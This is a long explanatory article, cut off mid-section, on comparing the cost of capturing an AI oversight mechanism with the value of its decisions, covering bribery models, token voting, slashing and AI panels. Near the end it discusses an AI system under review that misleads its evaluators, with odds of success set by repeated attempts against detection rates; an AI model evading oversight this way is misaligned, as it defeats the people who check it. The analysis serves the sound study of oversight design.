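# Cost of capture compared with value controlled as a test for AI oversight mechanisms

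## The test and the four kinds of oversight it is applied to

An AI oversight mechanism is a procedure by which people or AI systems approve, reject or rank what an AI system does or may do. Those who decide may be a committee of experts, the holders of a digital token, or other AI systems. Someone outside the mechanism usually has a stake in the decision, and may expect to lose less by winning over those who decide than by accepting an honest verdict. The test estimates how strong that temptation is by comparing the cost of capture, which is the least an attacker expects to lose in order to control a decision, with the value controlled, which is what the decision is worth. If the cost is lower than the value, the mechanism is vulnerable to capture.

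The test's comparison of cost with value comes from blockchain projects, where votes often have a market price. The older idea of capture comes from the study of how industries get regulators to serve their interests.

### Capture and honest error

Capture means making a mechanism decide as an outsider wishes, by buying, renting, bribing, appointing or misleading those who decide. The term comes from the study of regulation. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) apply it to regulation that "consistently or repeatedly" favours an industry over the public it should protect, and only where the industry intended this and worked to bring it about. An agency whose rulings please an industry may instead have made mistakes, drifted, or served the public in a way that happened to suit the industry too, and Carpenter and Moss count none of these as capture. They admit that their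 definition will miss some real cases, but accept this because they think observers allege capture far too readily.

AI oversight needs a slightly wider definition of capture. "Consistently or repeatedly" fits an agency that writes rules for decades, but a single vote can release a dangerous model or empty a treasury, so one captured decision is enough. The outsider can also be a rival or a thief instead of the regulated company, but the definition still requires intent.

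AI evaluators can fail on their own in ways that would help an attacker. In *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked language models to grade 120 written answers, 72 of which human raters had scored below the passing mark. Committees of one, three, five and seven small models, deciding by majority, approved a median of 44 to 45 of those 72, and larger committees did no better than single models. Nobody had bribed or tricked the models, so comparing the cost of a bribe with the value of the prize would miss this failure.

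An error that an outsider deliberately causes counts as capture. Sun and colleagues analyse it separately from vote buying and prove that each limits what an attacker has to pay. However large a deposit the evaluators stand to lose, an attacker who can induce a shared mistake pays no more than it costs to induce that mistake.

### Four ways of reaching a decision

**Token or stake voting** weights each vote in proportion to the tradable tokens, called governance tokens, that the voter holds, borrows or locks up. Its main users are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which keep their funds and rules in blockchain programs and usually govern themselves by token votes. *A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2025) describes the usual process. A member posts a proposal on a forum, and other members comment for a set period. The sponsor then files a formal version, for which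 some DAOs require a minimum holding (2.5 million tokens at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange). Holders vote or let a delegate vote with their tokens. If the vote takes place on the blockchain and the proposal passes, a program carries out the change, often after a delay of some days. If the vote takes place elsewhere, a trusted team has to carry out the result and can refuse. An attacker can therefore target the holders, the delegates or that team.

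Some AI projects already judge models this way. Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work, has validators score the output of AI models and takes the median of their scores, weighted by stake. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, found that in over half of Bittensor's 64 sub-networks, fewer than 1% of the wallets held a 51% majority of the stake. Their data end in February 2025, just before a protocol change that they expected to alter these figures. *TRUST* (2025) proposes a system for auditing the reasoning of language models in which auditors also put money at risk. Those who guess or cheat lose it through slashing, the automatic destruction of a voter's deposit when misconduct is proved.

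**A reviewer panel** is a group of named people, appointed for their expertise, who vote or advise. In June 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 experts to help enforce the EU's AI law, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the members, or 31 of the 60, to agree before the panel sends a formal alert about a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert and decides whether to act on it. During their two-year terms, the experts may not work for an AI provider or hold a contract with one, and the public can read their declarations of interest. An AI company that wanted to block an alert would need 30 members to decline to support it. It could instead try to influence the officials who may close the alert,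 or those who choose the members.

Such a panel's decisions can have large commercial consequences. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that independent experts would verify any declaration by the company that it had built artificial general intelligence. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the panel confirmed the declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel's vote could therefore have ended one of the world's largest companies' access to that research early. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through successive announcements and concludes that a new agreement ended it in April 2026.

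**Agreement among AI agents** uses software in place of people. Several agents examine the same matter and each returns a verdict, then a fixed rule such as majority or unanimity turns the verdicts into a decision. Computer scientists call a member of such a group Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including maliciously. Classical protocols guarantee agreement as long as the number of Byzantine members stays below a stated limit, but this guarantee does not carry over to language models. In the experiments in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), one Byzantine agent was enough to make the group's attempts at consensus collapse. Blocking a decision gives an outsider less control than steering it, and counts as capture only if the outsider profits from deadlock.

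The agents have no assets of their own, so an attacker would bribe an agent's operator or tamper with what the agent reads. Agents often share a model, a set of instructions or a source of documents, and whoever controls the shared part can influence every vote at once. Many designs can be captured with less control than that. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey of 52 multi-agent systems in which 68% either let one agent decide for all or took a simple plurality.

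**A debate judge** hears two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and names the winner. The judge may be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model that scores or rules on another AI system's output. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the right answer alone can still tell which argument holds up against rebuttal. An outsider could bribe a human judge or corrupt the developer of an AI judge. The debaters could also capture the judge through their arguments, but this is hard to classify because debaters are supposed to persuade the judge.

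Sun and colleagues, writing about the related case of evaluating work that AI agents do for pay, offer a usable way to distinguish persuading a judge from misleading it. They single out messages that change an honest evaluator's report while the facts relevant to the task stay the same. By that standard, a debater who wins on phrasing alone has misled the judge, but bringing up a new fact counts as persuasion. Misleading the judge this way may cost little more than the computing time needed to try out phrasings.

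Real systems can combine these designs. In Ruan and Zhang's proposal, AI agents vote on the working rules of a shared economy, software carries them out, and human owners judge the results. An attacker would look for the cheapest place to change the decision, so an estimate of the cost of capturing the whole system has to start there.

### The test and a worked case

The cost of capture, C, is the least an attacker expects to lose in order to control the decision, after accounting for resale, refunds and penalties. The value controlled, V, is what the captured decision is worth, measured either as the attacker's gain or as harm to others. The capture ratio is C divided by V. When V is the attacker's gain, capture is profitable if the ratio is below 1.

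Suppose that nine reviewers decide by majority whether a company may deploy an AI system, that approval is worth $10 million to the company, and that each reviewer would sell a vote for $50,000. Five votes are enough:

C = 5 × $50,000 = $250,000

C / V = $250,000 / $10,000,000 = 0.025

The company would pay two and a half cents for each dollar it gained. To raise the ratio to 1, each vote would have to cost $2 million. Enlarging the panel at the original price per vote would also work, but the panel would need 399 reviewers.

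Changing the voting rule offers limited protection, because raising the cost of buying an approval lowers the cost of buying a refusal. If approval had to be unanimous, the company would need all nine votes, at $450,000, and the ratio would rise to 0.045. But a competitor who stood to gain $10 million from a refusal would then need only one reviewer, for $50,000, a ratio of 0.005. A mechanism therefore has a separate capture ratio for each outcome that somebody might want to buy.

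The choice of V matters as much. Suppose the deployment would earn the company only $200,000 but do $10 million of damage to other people. If V is the company's gain, the ratio is 1.25 and the bribe is a bad investment. The ratio is still 0.025 if V is the harm, and that is the figure to worry about if anyone might want the damage for its own sake.

This reasoning assumes that every reviewer can be bribed at some price, does what the bribe was for and tells nobody. If those assumptions hold, it shows only that an attack would be profitable. Showing that someone has attacked requires the kind of evidence of intent and action that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

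### Where the test comes from

Pranav Garimidi, Scott Duke Kominers and Tim Roughgarden gave the comparison a compact form in 2022, in a16z crypto's *DAO governance attacks, and how to avoid them*. (The publisher is the blockchain arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.) They were concerned with attackers who obtain votes legitimately, for instance by buying tokens on the open market, and then use them to manipulate the organisation for their own benefit. Cryptography is no protection, because the attacker breaks none of the system's rules. Their equation has three terms on the right:

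attacker's profit = value of the attack − cost of acquiring voting power − cost of executing the attack

A DAO is secure against such attacks if the attacker's profit is negative. The two costs add up to C, and the value of the attack is V in the sense of the attacker's gain, so a negative profit is equivalent to a capture ratio above 1. The ratio is useful for comparing small mechanisms with large ones, while the profit shows how much an attacker stands to gain. At a ratio of 0.5, capturing a $1,000 decision yields a profit of $500, which is hardly worth the effort, while capturing a $1 billion decision yields $500 million.

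Other work on blockchains compares the same quantities. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* models a platform with one large token holder, who weighs a private benefit against the cost of buying enough tokens to win a vote, given that the price rises as the holder buys. In networks where participants post deposits as security, the cost of capture is usually called the "cost of corruption". Li (2024), in *Mitigating Challenges in Ethereum's Proof-of-Stake Consensus*, gives an example in which pooling deposits across services raises it from $1 billion to $13 billion. Safety may not rise as much, because the pool guards many services at once and an attacker who corrupted it might profit from all of them. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024) examined 28 real incidents.

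Garimidi, Kominers and Roughgarden also explain why a market in votes is vulnerable to capture. A committed buyer who wants a large holding to build something and an attacker who wants it to take something both keep buying as the price rises, so their behaviour in the market is identical. They call this the indistinguishability problem. A higher price does not separate the two, and may drive away the committed buyer first if the attacker has more to gain. Designers therefore have to trade open access to votes against security. An appointed panel avoids part of the problem because somebody can check a candidate's employer and record before granting a vote, but whoever does the checking then becomes worth capturing.

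Applying the ratio to AI oversight extends this work beyond DAOs, where governance tokens have a quoted price and treasuries are open to inspection. An expert reviewer's vote has no quoted price, and no ledger records the value of permission to release a model. The closest to a direct application is Sun and colleagues' model, in which evaluators approve AI agents' work before payment. In that model, a deposit deters direct bribery if it exceeds the attacker's gain divided by the product of the number of approvals needed and the chance that an evaluator loses the deposit for a false approval. For a $10 million gain, five approvals and a 50% chance of losing the deposit, each evaluator would have to put up more than $4 million. If the quality of the work is a matter of judgment, there may be no proof of misconduct to justify punishment, and then a larger deposit would not deter bribery.

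Money is also only one of the means outsiders use to achieve capture. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models of revolving doors between agencies and industry, lobbying through information, and coercive pressure. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a run of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left for a vice-presidency at a regulated company. They say that this makes capture plausible but does not prove it. A future salary can be included in C as a sum of money, but a threat is harder to include because it may cost the attacker almost nothing and still sway a reviewer who would have refused any bribe.

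## How to measure the cost of capture and the value controlled

The cost of capture, C, should include only the money an attacker can't recover. An attacker who spends $100 million on votes may still hold votes worth almost that much after the decision, so counting the full purchase price makes a mechanism look safer than it is. People also tend to overestimate the value controlled, V, by counting everything the decision affects, when an attacker can often take only part of it. This makes the mechanism look weaker than it is.

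### What an attacker loses

For an attacker who wins control by acquiring votes, the expected cost is:

C = price paid − resale value + rent or interest + fees + expected penalty

A large buyer raises the price when buying and lowers it when selling, so the resale value usually falls short of the price paid. Interest is what the same money would have earned elsewhere. *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain* (Gans and Gandal, 2019) calculates it by multiplying the value of the holding by the interest rate for the period. An attacker who borrows the votes pays a similar sum as rent. Fees tend to be small. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) models an attacker who spreads tokens over many wallets, and includes a one-off setup cost and a charge for filling each wallet and voting from it. The expected penalty is the size of the punishment multiplied by its probability.

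Suppose an attacker needs $100 million worth of votes for one week, and the captured decision would bring in $20 million. The cost of capture depends almost entirely on how the attacker gets the votes and what happens to the votes afterwards.

| What the attacker does | Loss | Capture ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rents the votes for a week at 5% a year | about $96,000 | 0.005 |
| Buys them and resells at a 10% loss | $10 million | 0.5 |
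| Buys them and loses them all to slashing | $100 million | 5 |

The cost of capture, C, is the least the attacker expects to lose, so the cheapest available method determines it. If the attacker can rent votes with a market value of $100 million for seven days at 5% a year, the rent is $100 million × 0.05 × 7/365, or about $96,000. A designer who uses the market value as C overstates it about a thousandfold.

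Slashing helps only as far as it is likely to happen. The attacker cannot both resell a token and have it destroyed, so the expected loss in this case runs from $10 million, if slashing never happens, to $100 million, if it always does:

C = $10 million + (chance of slashing × $90 million)

A 50% chance of slashing gives an expected cost of $55 million. The attack becomes unprofitable once the chance passes about 11%, but even that chance requires somebody to prove misconduct. Slashing also affects the rental market, because a lender whose tokens might be destroyed will ask for collateral. A borrower who forfeits $100 million in collateral is no better off than a buyer.

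The cost of capture also depends on how long the attacker must hold the tokens. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes a user who bought a large quantity of tokens in Aave, a blockchain lending service, and held them only during votes on two proposals that would have harmed the service's stability. Brief ownership is enough wherever buyers get voting rights immediately. Some DAOs make holders lock up their tokens, and a few give more votes to those who accept a longer lock. With a one-year lock, the interest in the worked case would rise from $96,000 to $5 million, and the attacker would be exposed to any effect of the decision on the token's price.

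An attacker whose attempt fails pays the cost and gets nothing. If the chance of success is q, an attack is profitable on average only when V is greater than C divided by q. At a 50% chance, the $10 million loss on buying and reselling becomes an average of $20 million per success, and the attacker in the worked case only breaks even. The chance of success depends partly on the organisation's rules. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) traces the success or failure of real attacks on DAOs to their designers' choices. An attacker who sees a vote going badly may also be able to sell early and lose less.

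### Flow costs and stock costs

The gap between $96,000 and $100 million reflects the difference between flow costs and stock costs, which the economist Eric Budish uses to analyse blockchains. A flow cost is the cost of holding a resource for a while, such as rent or interest, while a stock cost is the loss of the resource itself. His main case in *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) is what it takes to secure Bitcoin, a network that anyone may join anonymously.

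Bitcoin miners use computing power to compete for the right to add the next block of transactions to a shared record, about once every ten minutes. If two versions of the record conflict, the network accepts the one with the most computing work behind it. A miner with more than half of the computing power could therefore "double spend" by paying for something, waiting for delivery, and then publishing a version in which the payment never happened.

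Budish's argument takes three lines. Let N be the amount of honest computing power, c the cost of running one unit of it for the time it takes to add a block, and p the payment that miners receive per block. Because anyone can join, miners keep entering until their costs use up the payment:

N × c = p

An outside attacker must bring A times the honest power, with A above 1, and keep it running for t blocks. The attack is unprofitable if:

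A × N × c × t > V

Substituting the first line into the second gives:

p > V / (A × t)

The network must therefore keep paying its honest miners a sum per block that is large compared with what one attack could gain (V). Budish considers an attacker who spreads payments over an hour and waits another hour for delivery. The cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest miners' computing power (A) for about 14 blocks (t), so A × t is about 20 and miners must receive at least 5% of V per block. Bitcoin's miners have in recent years received about $250,000 per block, which would deter attacks worth up to about $5 million. Deterring an attack worth $1 billion would take $50 million per block, or $2.6 trillion a year.

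Even $5 million may overstate the cost, because the attacker collects the miners' payments during the attack. In Gans and Gandal's example, bitcoin trades at $10,000 and each block earns 12.5 bitcoins. An attacker with 1% more power than the honest miners would spend about $4.5 million over six hours and earn back all but $45,000, though in practice such a thin majority would need longer to overtake the honest record. Budish proves that the net cost falls to zero if the attacker's equipment is as efficient as everyone else's, the network does not make mining harder during the attack, and the currency keeps its price. He calls the absence of any friction unrealistic, but the result shows that a flow cost can be very small when the mechanism pays attackers for taking part.

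An attack costs far more if the attacker loses the equipment. Budish estimates that Bitcoin's specialised mining machines, which are useless for almost anything else, are worth about $12.5 billion. That is some 2,500 times the flow cost, and he suggests that it may explain why nobody has yet attacked the largest cryptocurrencies in this way. But something has to cause that loss. If the currency collapses after an attack, honest owners lose as well, and anyone who would profit from a collapse has a new reason to attack. If a court punishes the attacker, the network depends on the legal system that its designers meant to do without.

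Budish's comparison with ordinary security is useful for oversight in general. A bank robber has to overcome the guards and the police who come to help them, and then risks prison. In the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, that risk is the chance of being caught multiplied by the punishment, and one court system can deter a great many robberies at once. Long relationships also deter cheating, because a cheat loses all the future business. A named reviewer risks a career with each bribed vote, provided that somebody could find out about the bribe, while someone who rents tokens anonymously for a week risks only the rent.

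### When a mechanism can punish only the guilty

Ideally, a mechanism would impose a stock cost on attackers and no cost on anyone else. Slashing is meant to do this, and Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, prove when it can. They study attacks that leave honest participants with two conflicting records, such as payments of the same coin to two people. They call a network "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if, while market prices stay fixed, honest participants can always recover their whole investment and attackers cannot recover all of theirs after any such attack.

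Whether a network can meet both conditions depends on who is online and how reliably messages arrive. No design can meet both if honest participants may go offline at any time, as Bitcoin allows, and the attacker has half the resources. Suppose two groups of equal size each keep a record without hearing from the other, and one group, the attackers, stays silent on purpose. A newcomer who later sees both records cannot tell which group that was, so a rule that punished the attackers in this case would punish the honest group if the roles were reversed.

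If messages can be delayed for an unknown length of time, an attack can succeed even when all the honest participants stay online. An attacker with one third of the resources can send conflicting messages to two groups that cannot reach each other, then sell its holdings before they discover the conflict.

Slashing can work if honest participants stay online and messages arrive within a known time, perhaps a day or a week in an emergency. Budish and his co-authors design a network that, under these conditions, punishes any attacker with less than two thirds of the total stake. If an attack produces conflicting records, the signatures on them identify the participants who approved both. The network holds deposits long enough for this evidence to reach everyone before the culprits can withdraw. The honest participants then agree on a new record that removes the culprits' deposits.

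The attacker is guaranteed to lose one third of the total stake, because the attack succeeds only if that much stake is used to sign both records. If deposits total $300 million, an attacker who holds $120 million loses $100 million and keeps $20 million. An attacker with $180 million also loses $100 million but keeps $80 million, or 44% of the original holding. An attacker with $200 million is no longer guaranteed to lose anything, because they can withdraw the money before the punishment takes effect.

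This theorem covers only the cost of an attack. Budish and colleagues leave out whatever the attacker gains elsewhere, so "expensive" means that the attacker loses part of the investment, which could still be less than the prize. The theorem also covers only attacks that leave proof. Attackers can halt a network that needs a two-thirds majority by refusing to vote, which is hard to distinguish from a computer failure. Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain network, therefore penalises missed votes slowly. In *Trust at Scale*, Budish calculates that halting Ethereum for a day would cost an attacker 0.09% of the honest stake, and halting it for two weeks would cost about 20.5%.

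AI oversight will rarely produce the kind of proof the theorem requires. A bribed reviewer who approves a dangerous model signs only one verdict, with no second one to contradict it, so C should not include the full deposit.

### What the decision is worth to an attacker

Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, define both sides of the test for blockchains that rely on deposits. The cost of corruption is the minimum loss that any adversary must incur to mount a successful attack. The profit from corruption is the maximum profit that an adversary can extract from one. The system is safe in the economic sense if:

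cost of corruption > profit from corruption

The cost of an attack corresponds to C, and the profit from it corresponds to V when V means the attacker's gain. Nobody can observe either quantity directly, so Deb and colleagues compare a lower bound on the cost with an upper bound on the profit, so that errors overstate the risk. If an attack needs a third of the stake and slashing works, they put the cost at a third of the stake. Without slashing they put it near zero, because an attacker can offer bribes that depend on the result and pay almost nothing.

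Their treatment of profit shows how much the choice of V can matter. In June 2023 Ethereum carried about $410 billion in assets and had $33 billion in deposits. Taking a third of the deposits, $11 billion, as the cost of capture, the capture ratio would be 0.03 if an attacker could take all the assets. Deb and colleagues argue that an attacker could only reverse recent payments, because honest participants check every transaction and would reject a record that handed over other people's property. They therefore count the payments made during the short period when people could not yet agree which of two conflicting records came first. They exclude any payment that can be undone completely, and keep those for which somebody has already handed over something outside the blockchain, such as dollars from an exchange. If the recipients wait for that period to pass before handing anything over,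 they exclude those payments too.

At each step they take the highest total possible at any time, since the attacker chooses when to attack. Averages would be badly misleading. Budish found that in 2023 the busiest hour for Bitcoin payments had about 7.5 times the average volume.

The same approach works for a DAO's treasury. Suppose it holds $50 million, of which $30 million is in the DAO's own token. An attacker who stole everything might find no buyers for those tokens, because the theft would have destroyed confidence in them. If the attacker only wants money, V is the other $20 million, which the attacker can extract.

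**Side bets** can add to the gain from capture. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes a trader who short-sells a DAO's token, borrowing and selling it in the hope of buying it back at a lower price, and then votes for something that will push the price down. If an attacker holds $100 million of tokens and has short-sold $150 million of the same token, a 10% fall costs $10 million on the holding and earns $15 million on the short sale. The attacker then profits from the damage to the token that was supposed to deter the attack. Token holders at UMA, a service that settles disputed bets, may have bet on the very question they are deciding. In AI oversight, someone who could get a panel to refuse a company's new model could first bet against the company's shares.

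Markets limit what such bets can earn. Wang, Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *LASB*, estimate that on January 8, 2026 an attacker would have needed $24.1 billion in equipment and energy to overpower Bitcoin but could have cashed out only about $1.02 billion, which gives a capture ratio of about 24. A bet large enough to pay for the attack would alert the firms that stand ready to trade. In the simulations, these firms noticed it after about 80 minutes and withdrew. Exchanges might also be unable to pay out the winnings.

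That comfortable ratio depends heavily on C, though. Wang and colleagues charge the attacker for the whole stock of equipment and assume that none of it can be resold. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) argues instead that bribing existing miners costs far less than people had believed, and that an attack combining short-selling with double-spending could turn a profit. If C were Budish's flow cost of about $5 million, its ratio to the $1.02 billion would be 0.005. The two sides could therefore agree on how much an attacker can extract but disagree on whether Bitcoin is safe. Which side is right depends on how many miners would take a bribe, which an estimate of market depth can't show.

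**Repeated decisions** raise V when control lasts. Suppose a captured body makes one decision a month, each worth $1 million to the attacker, and after each decision the attacker has a 90% chance of keeping control for the next. The expected total is $1 million ÷ (1 − 0.9), or $10 million. C has to cover the same period. Holding $100 million of tokens for the expected ten months costs about $4.2 million in interest, compared with the $96,000 for one week.

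An attacker can also control several decisions at once if one set of deposits protects them all. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, give an example with four services, each worth one unit to an attacker. Three participants with one unit of deposit each can corrupt all four. They gain four units and lose only three, because slashing can destroy each deposit only once. Assessing each service separately would miss this. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) allows the joint profit to differ from the sum of the separate profits, as it may when, for example, two of the attacks would rob the same victim. A pool of AI reviewers that works for many developers raises the same issue, since one successful bribe or trick may work for every model they review.

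Durvasula and Roughgarden also show why a ratio barely above 1 gives little protection. If software errors suddenly destroy a small part of the deposits, some attacks become profitable, and the slashing that follows them can make others profitable. They prove that if attacks cost at least 10% more than they yield in profit, a sudden loss of 0.1% of the stake cannot grow into a loss of more than 1.1%. This guarantee disappears as the margin approaches zero. Their result takes the profit from each attack as given, and they call developing tools to estimate it an important open problem.

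### The attacker's gain and the harm to others

When someone robs a treasury, the attacker gains what the members lose, so it makes little difference whether the test uses the gain or the loss. The choice matters more for a decision about releasing an AI model, because the developer collects the revenue while other people bear much of the risk.

Suppose a panel decides whether a developer may release a model this quarter or must wait for more testing. Capturing the panel would cost $50 million, and releasing early is worth $20 million to the developer. Early release also carries a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage to other people, an expected harm of $1 billion.

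Ratio using the developer's gain = $50 million / $20 million = 2.5

Ratio using the harm = $50 million / $1 billion = 0.05

The panel is safe by the first calculation and badly underprotected by the second. The results can also differ in the other direction. If the model were harmless and early release were worth $200 million to the developer, the ratio of cost to value would be 0.25 and the developer would have a strong incentive to capture the panel, but that decision would pose little danger to the public.

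The gain is the right measure for predicting whether this developer will try to capture the panel. It doesn't measure how bad the result would be if somebody else tried, or if the estimate of the gain were wrong. The gain could easily be more than $20 million, for instance if being first to market decided which of two companies survived. The harm is a better guide to how much protection the panel deserves, and it should weigh more heavily in a release decision, especially if the developer means to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

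A wrongful refusal also harms everyone who would have benefited from the model. Estimates of either harm will be rough. In the example, changing the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.01% would cut the expected harm to $10 million and raise the ratio to 5, but a panel probably could not tell those two probabilities apart for a new kind of system. It is more honest to give the ratio as a range, which may extend from below 1 to above 1.

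Deb and colleagues draw a related distinction between two standards of safety. The ordinary standard ensures that an attack loses money, but a malicious adversary may attack anyway and harm honest users. Under what they call strong safety, no honest user loses any funds. They would achieve this with insurance paid from slashed deposits, which can work if the losses are financial and smaller than the deposits, but no deposit would cover $100 billion in damage.

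### Attackers who are not after money

A government might want to delay a rival country's AI system or obtain the weights of a powerful model, and it might be willing to lose money on either. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) reports Harvey's estimate of the cost of attacking Bitcoin for one week, and concludes that a determined state could afford the attack. Wang and colleagues exclude state attackers from their main analysis because a state may want disruption more than profit.

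For an attacker of this kind, C has to be compared with what the attacker is willing to spend. Capturing the panel in the example would cost $50 million. That would deter a developer who stands to gain $20 million, but a large state could pay it from a single agency's budget. Making capture more expensive may therefore not help much unless the cost rises by orders of magnitude. Detection could help more. Wang and colleagues point out that even a state would struggle to hide an attack on Bitcoin, which would need about 1.4 million machines and at least 5.2 gigawatts of continuous power. Bribing five reviewers leaves no such trace, and courts may be unable to punish the officials who arranged it.

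The comparison is even harder when the attacker is the AI system under review. Such a system may not seek approval by improper means, but if its training rewarded it for satisfying evaluators, it may have learned to mislead them. Most of the terms in C then don't apply, because the system has no money to spend or deposit to lose unless it controls a wallet, and the computing time it uses belongs to its developer.

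The expected penalty may also fall to zero. Suppose an honest review would lead the reviewers to reject the system and the developer to retrain it. If a system caught misleading the reviewers would also just be rejected and retrained, it faces no extra penalty for trying. A human applicant who was going to be turned down anyway could still be fined or prosecuted for misleading the reviewers.

The remaining factor is the chance of failure, which depends on how many attempts the system gets. If each attempt to mislead the reviewers has a 1% chance of success and nobody notices the failures, then 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If instead the reviewers have a 50% chance of catching each attempt, and the first catch ends the review, the overall chance of success is about 2%. For this attacker, the number of attempts and the detection rate are more informative than a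 dollar figure. V also has no market price for the system, so the only usable measure of it is the harm that a wrong approval would do.

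## Models of bribery, and why a vote can cost less than it decides

A committee member who would lose $100,000 if a measure passed may still sell a vote for it for a dollar, because a single vote seldom changes the result and so selling it seldom causes the loss. Several models show how a briber can use this to push the cost of capture, C, far below the harm that the decision does. The models rely on assumptions about trust, timing and conscience, and a committee is safer where those assumptions don't hold.

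### Paying only for a decisive vote

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can manipulate a committee at no cost by offering different rewards for decisive votes than for others. Suppose nine members vote at the same time on a measure that needs five votes to pass. Each member loses $100,000 if it passes, and cares only about that loss and money. The briber can see how everyone voted, and the members trust the briber to pay.

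A plain bribe pays a fixed sum for a yes vote. Any member could end up casting the fifth yes vote, which would cause the $100,000 loss. The offer must therefore slightly exceed $100,000 to be attractive whatever the others do. The briber needs five takers, so C is about $500,000.

The briber can do much better by offering each member $1 for a yes vote, plus $100,000 if that vote turns out to be pivotal. A member then faces these payoffs:

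| Other members voting yes | Vote no | Vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer | $0 | $1 |
| Exactly four | $0 | $1 (loses $100,000, receives $100,001) |
| Five or more | −$100,000 | −$99,999 |

Voting yes is a dollar better in every row, so all nine members vote yes. No single vote was pivotal, so the briber owes only $9 for a decision that costs the members $900,000 in total. A single official with one member's stake would have asked for $100,000.

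Some obvious safeguards don't help. Suppose a government threatens to dismiss the whole committee after a bad approval, and dismissal would cost each member another $200,000. Plain bribes would then cost $1.5 million. A briber who offers to pay only for pivotal votes would have to raise the promise from $100,000 to $300,000, but would still never pay it. Dal Bó points out in an earlier working version of the paper that the same threat would help deter bribery of a single regulator, who always casts the deciding vote.

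The scheme works only if members believe the briber would pay. If exactly five members voted yes, the briber would owe them just over $500,000, and no court would enforce the debt. Dal Bó examines a three-member committee that ignores any set of public offers totaling more than the briber stands to gain. If that gain exceeds the combined losses of two members, the briber can still win for almost nothing, because its offers to a majority are believable. A company that expects to face many committees is also more believable, because it has a reason to keep its word.

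The members would all be better off refusing, but agreeing to refuse isn't enough, because each still gains a dollar by breaking the agreement. They need a binding contract, such as one under which anyone who votes yes pays the others. In the 2004 version, Dal Bó suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose. Meeting regularly can also keep members from taking the bribe. If one member takes the dollar today and the others respond by taking theirs at every later meeting, that member stands to lose $100,000 each time. But the others can respond only if they see who voted yes, which the briber also needs to see.

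Dal Bó also lets the committee switch to unanimity, by secret ballot, after it has heard the offers. Every yes vote is then pivotal, so the briber would have to compensate all nine members, for a total of $900,000. Preventing the switch may be cheaper. If the switch needs nine votes, the briber can block it by compensating one member, for about $100,000. If any one member can force the switch, C rises to the full $900,000, but any member can then veto any proposal, including good ones.

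Conscience puts a price on the vote itself. Suppose voting yes costs a member $20,000 in guilt or reputation, whether or not the measure passes. The cheapest plan is now to buy six members, one more than necessary, so that none of them is pivotal:

6 × $20,000 = $120,000

Buying exactly five votes would make each one pivotal and cost 5 × $120,000, or $600,000. Punishing individual votes can make buying six just as expensive. A 10% chance of a $1 million penalty for selling a vote would by itself raise the price of six votes to $600,000. Members of an oversight panel should therefore be held accountable for their own votes, since a penalty that depends only on the panel's decision would still let a briber buy six votes cheaply.

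The briber also risks being reported with each member they approach. If every member has a 10% chance of reporting the offer, the chance of at least one report is 41% after approaching five members and 61% after approaching nine. In a small panel of professionals, the expected penalty could easily be the largest part of C.

### Simple offers can be cheap too

Bribers may struggle to explain such a contract quickly and discreetly. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, therefore allow only offers that pay a member for a yes vote regardless of how the others vote. They also assume that, if several outcomes are stable, the members settle on the one in which the measure is least likely to pass, which makes the briber's task harder.

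In their example, three members vote and two votes pass the measure. Each member privately knows how much they would lose if it passed. The briber knows only that every loss between zero and a maximum of, say, $100,000 is equally likely. Buying two members costs $200,000, because each would know their vote was decisive and might stand to lose the maximum. Buying all three costs only about $89,000.

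To see why, suppose members vote yes if their loss is below a fraction v of the maximum. Any one member is pivotal if exactly one of the other two votes yes, which has probability 2v(1 − v). For a member whose loss is exactly v, the expected loss from voting yes is:

v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v)

This is at most 8/27, which it reaches when v is 2/3. An offer slightly above 8/27 of $100,000, or about $29,600, therefore leaves no stable outcome in which the members resist. Bribing the third member makes each member less likely to be pivotal, so all three accept smaller bribes. Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that in larger committees the briber should bribe at least about 50% more members than the rule requires, or everyone if there aren't that many.

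The timing of payment can also make a vote cheap. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2020) models a leader who approaches members one after another. If the leader promises to pay only once the policy passes, a vote costs nearly nothing. Votes can cost considerably more if the leader pays up front, so members who distrust promises can raise the price by insisting on upfront payment.

### Votes that reward agreement

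Some mechanisms pay voters for agreeing with the majority, because nobody is available to check the answer. If everyone expects the others to be honest, honesty pays. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a way to turn this reward against the mechanism, which the computer scientist Andrew Miller devised. (Vitalik Buterin is a founder of Ethereum. P is the reward and epsilon is a very small extra sum.)

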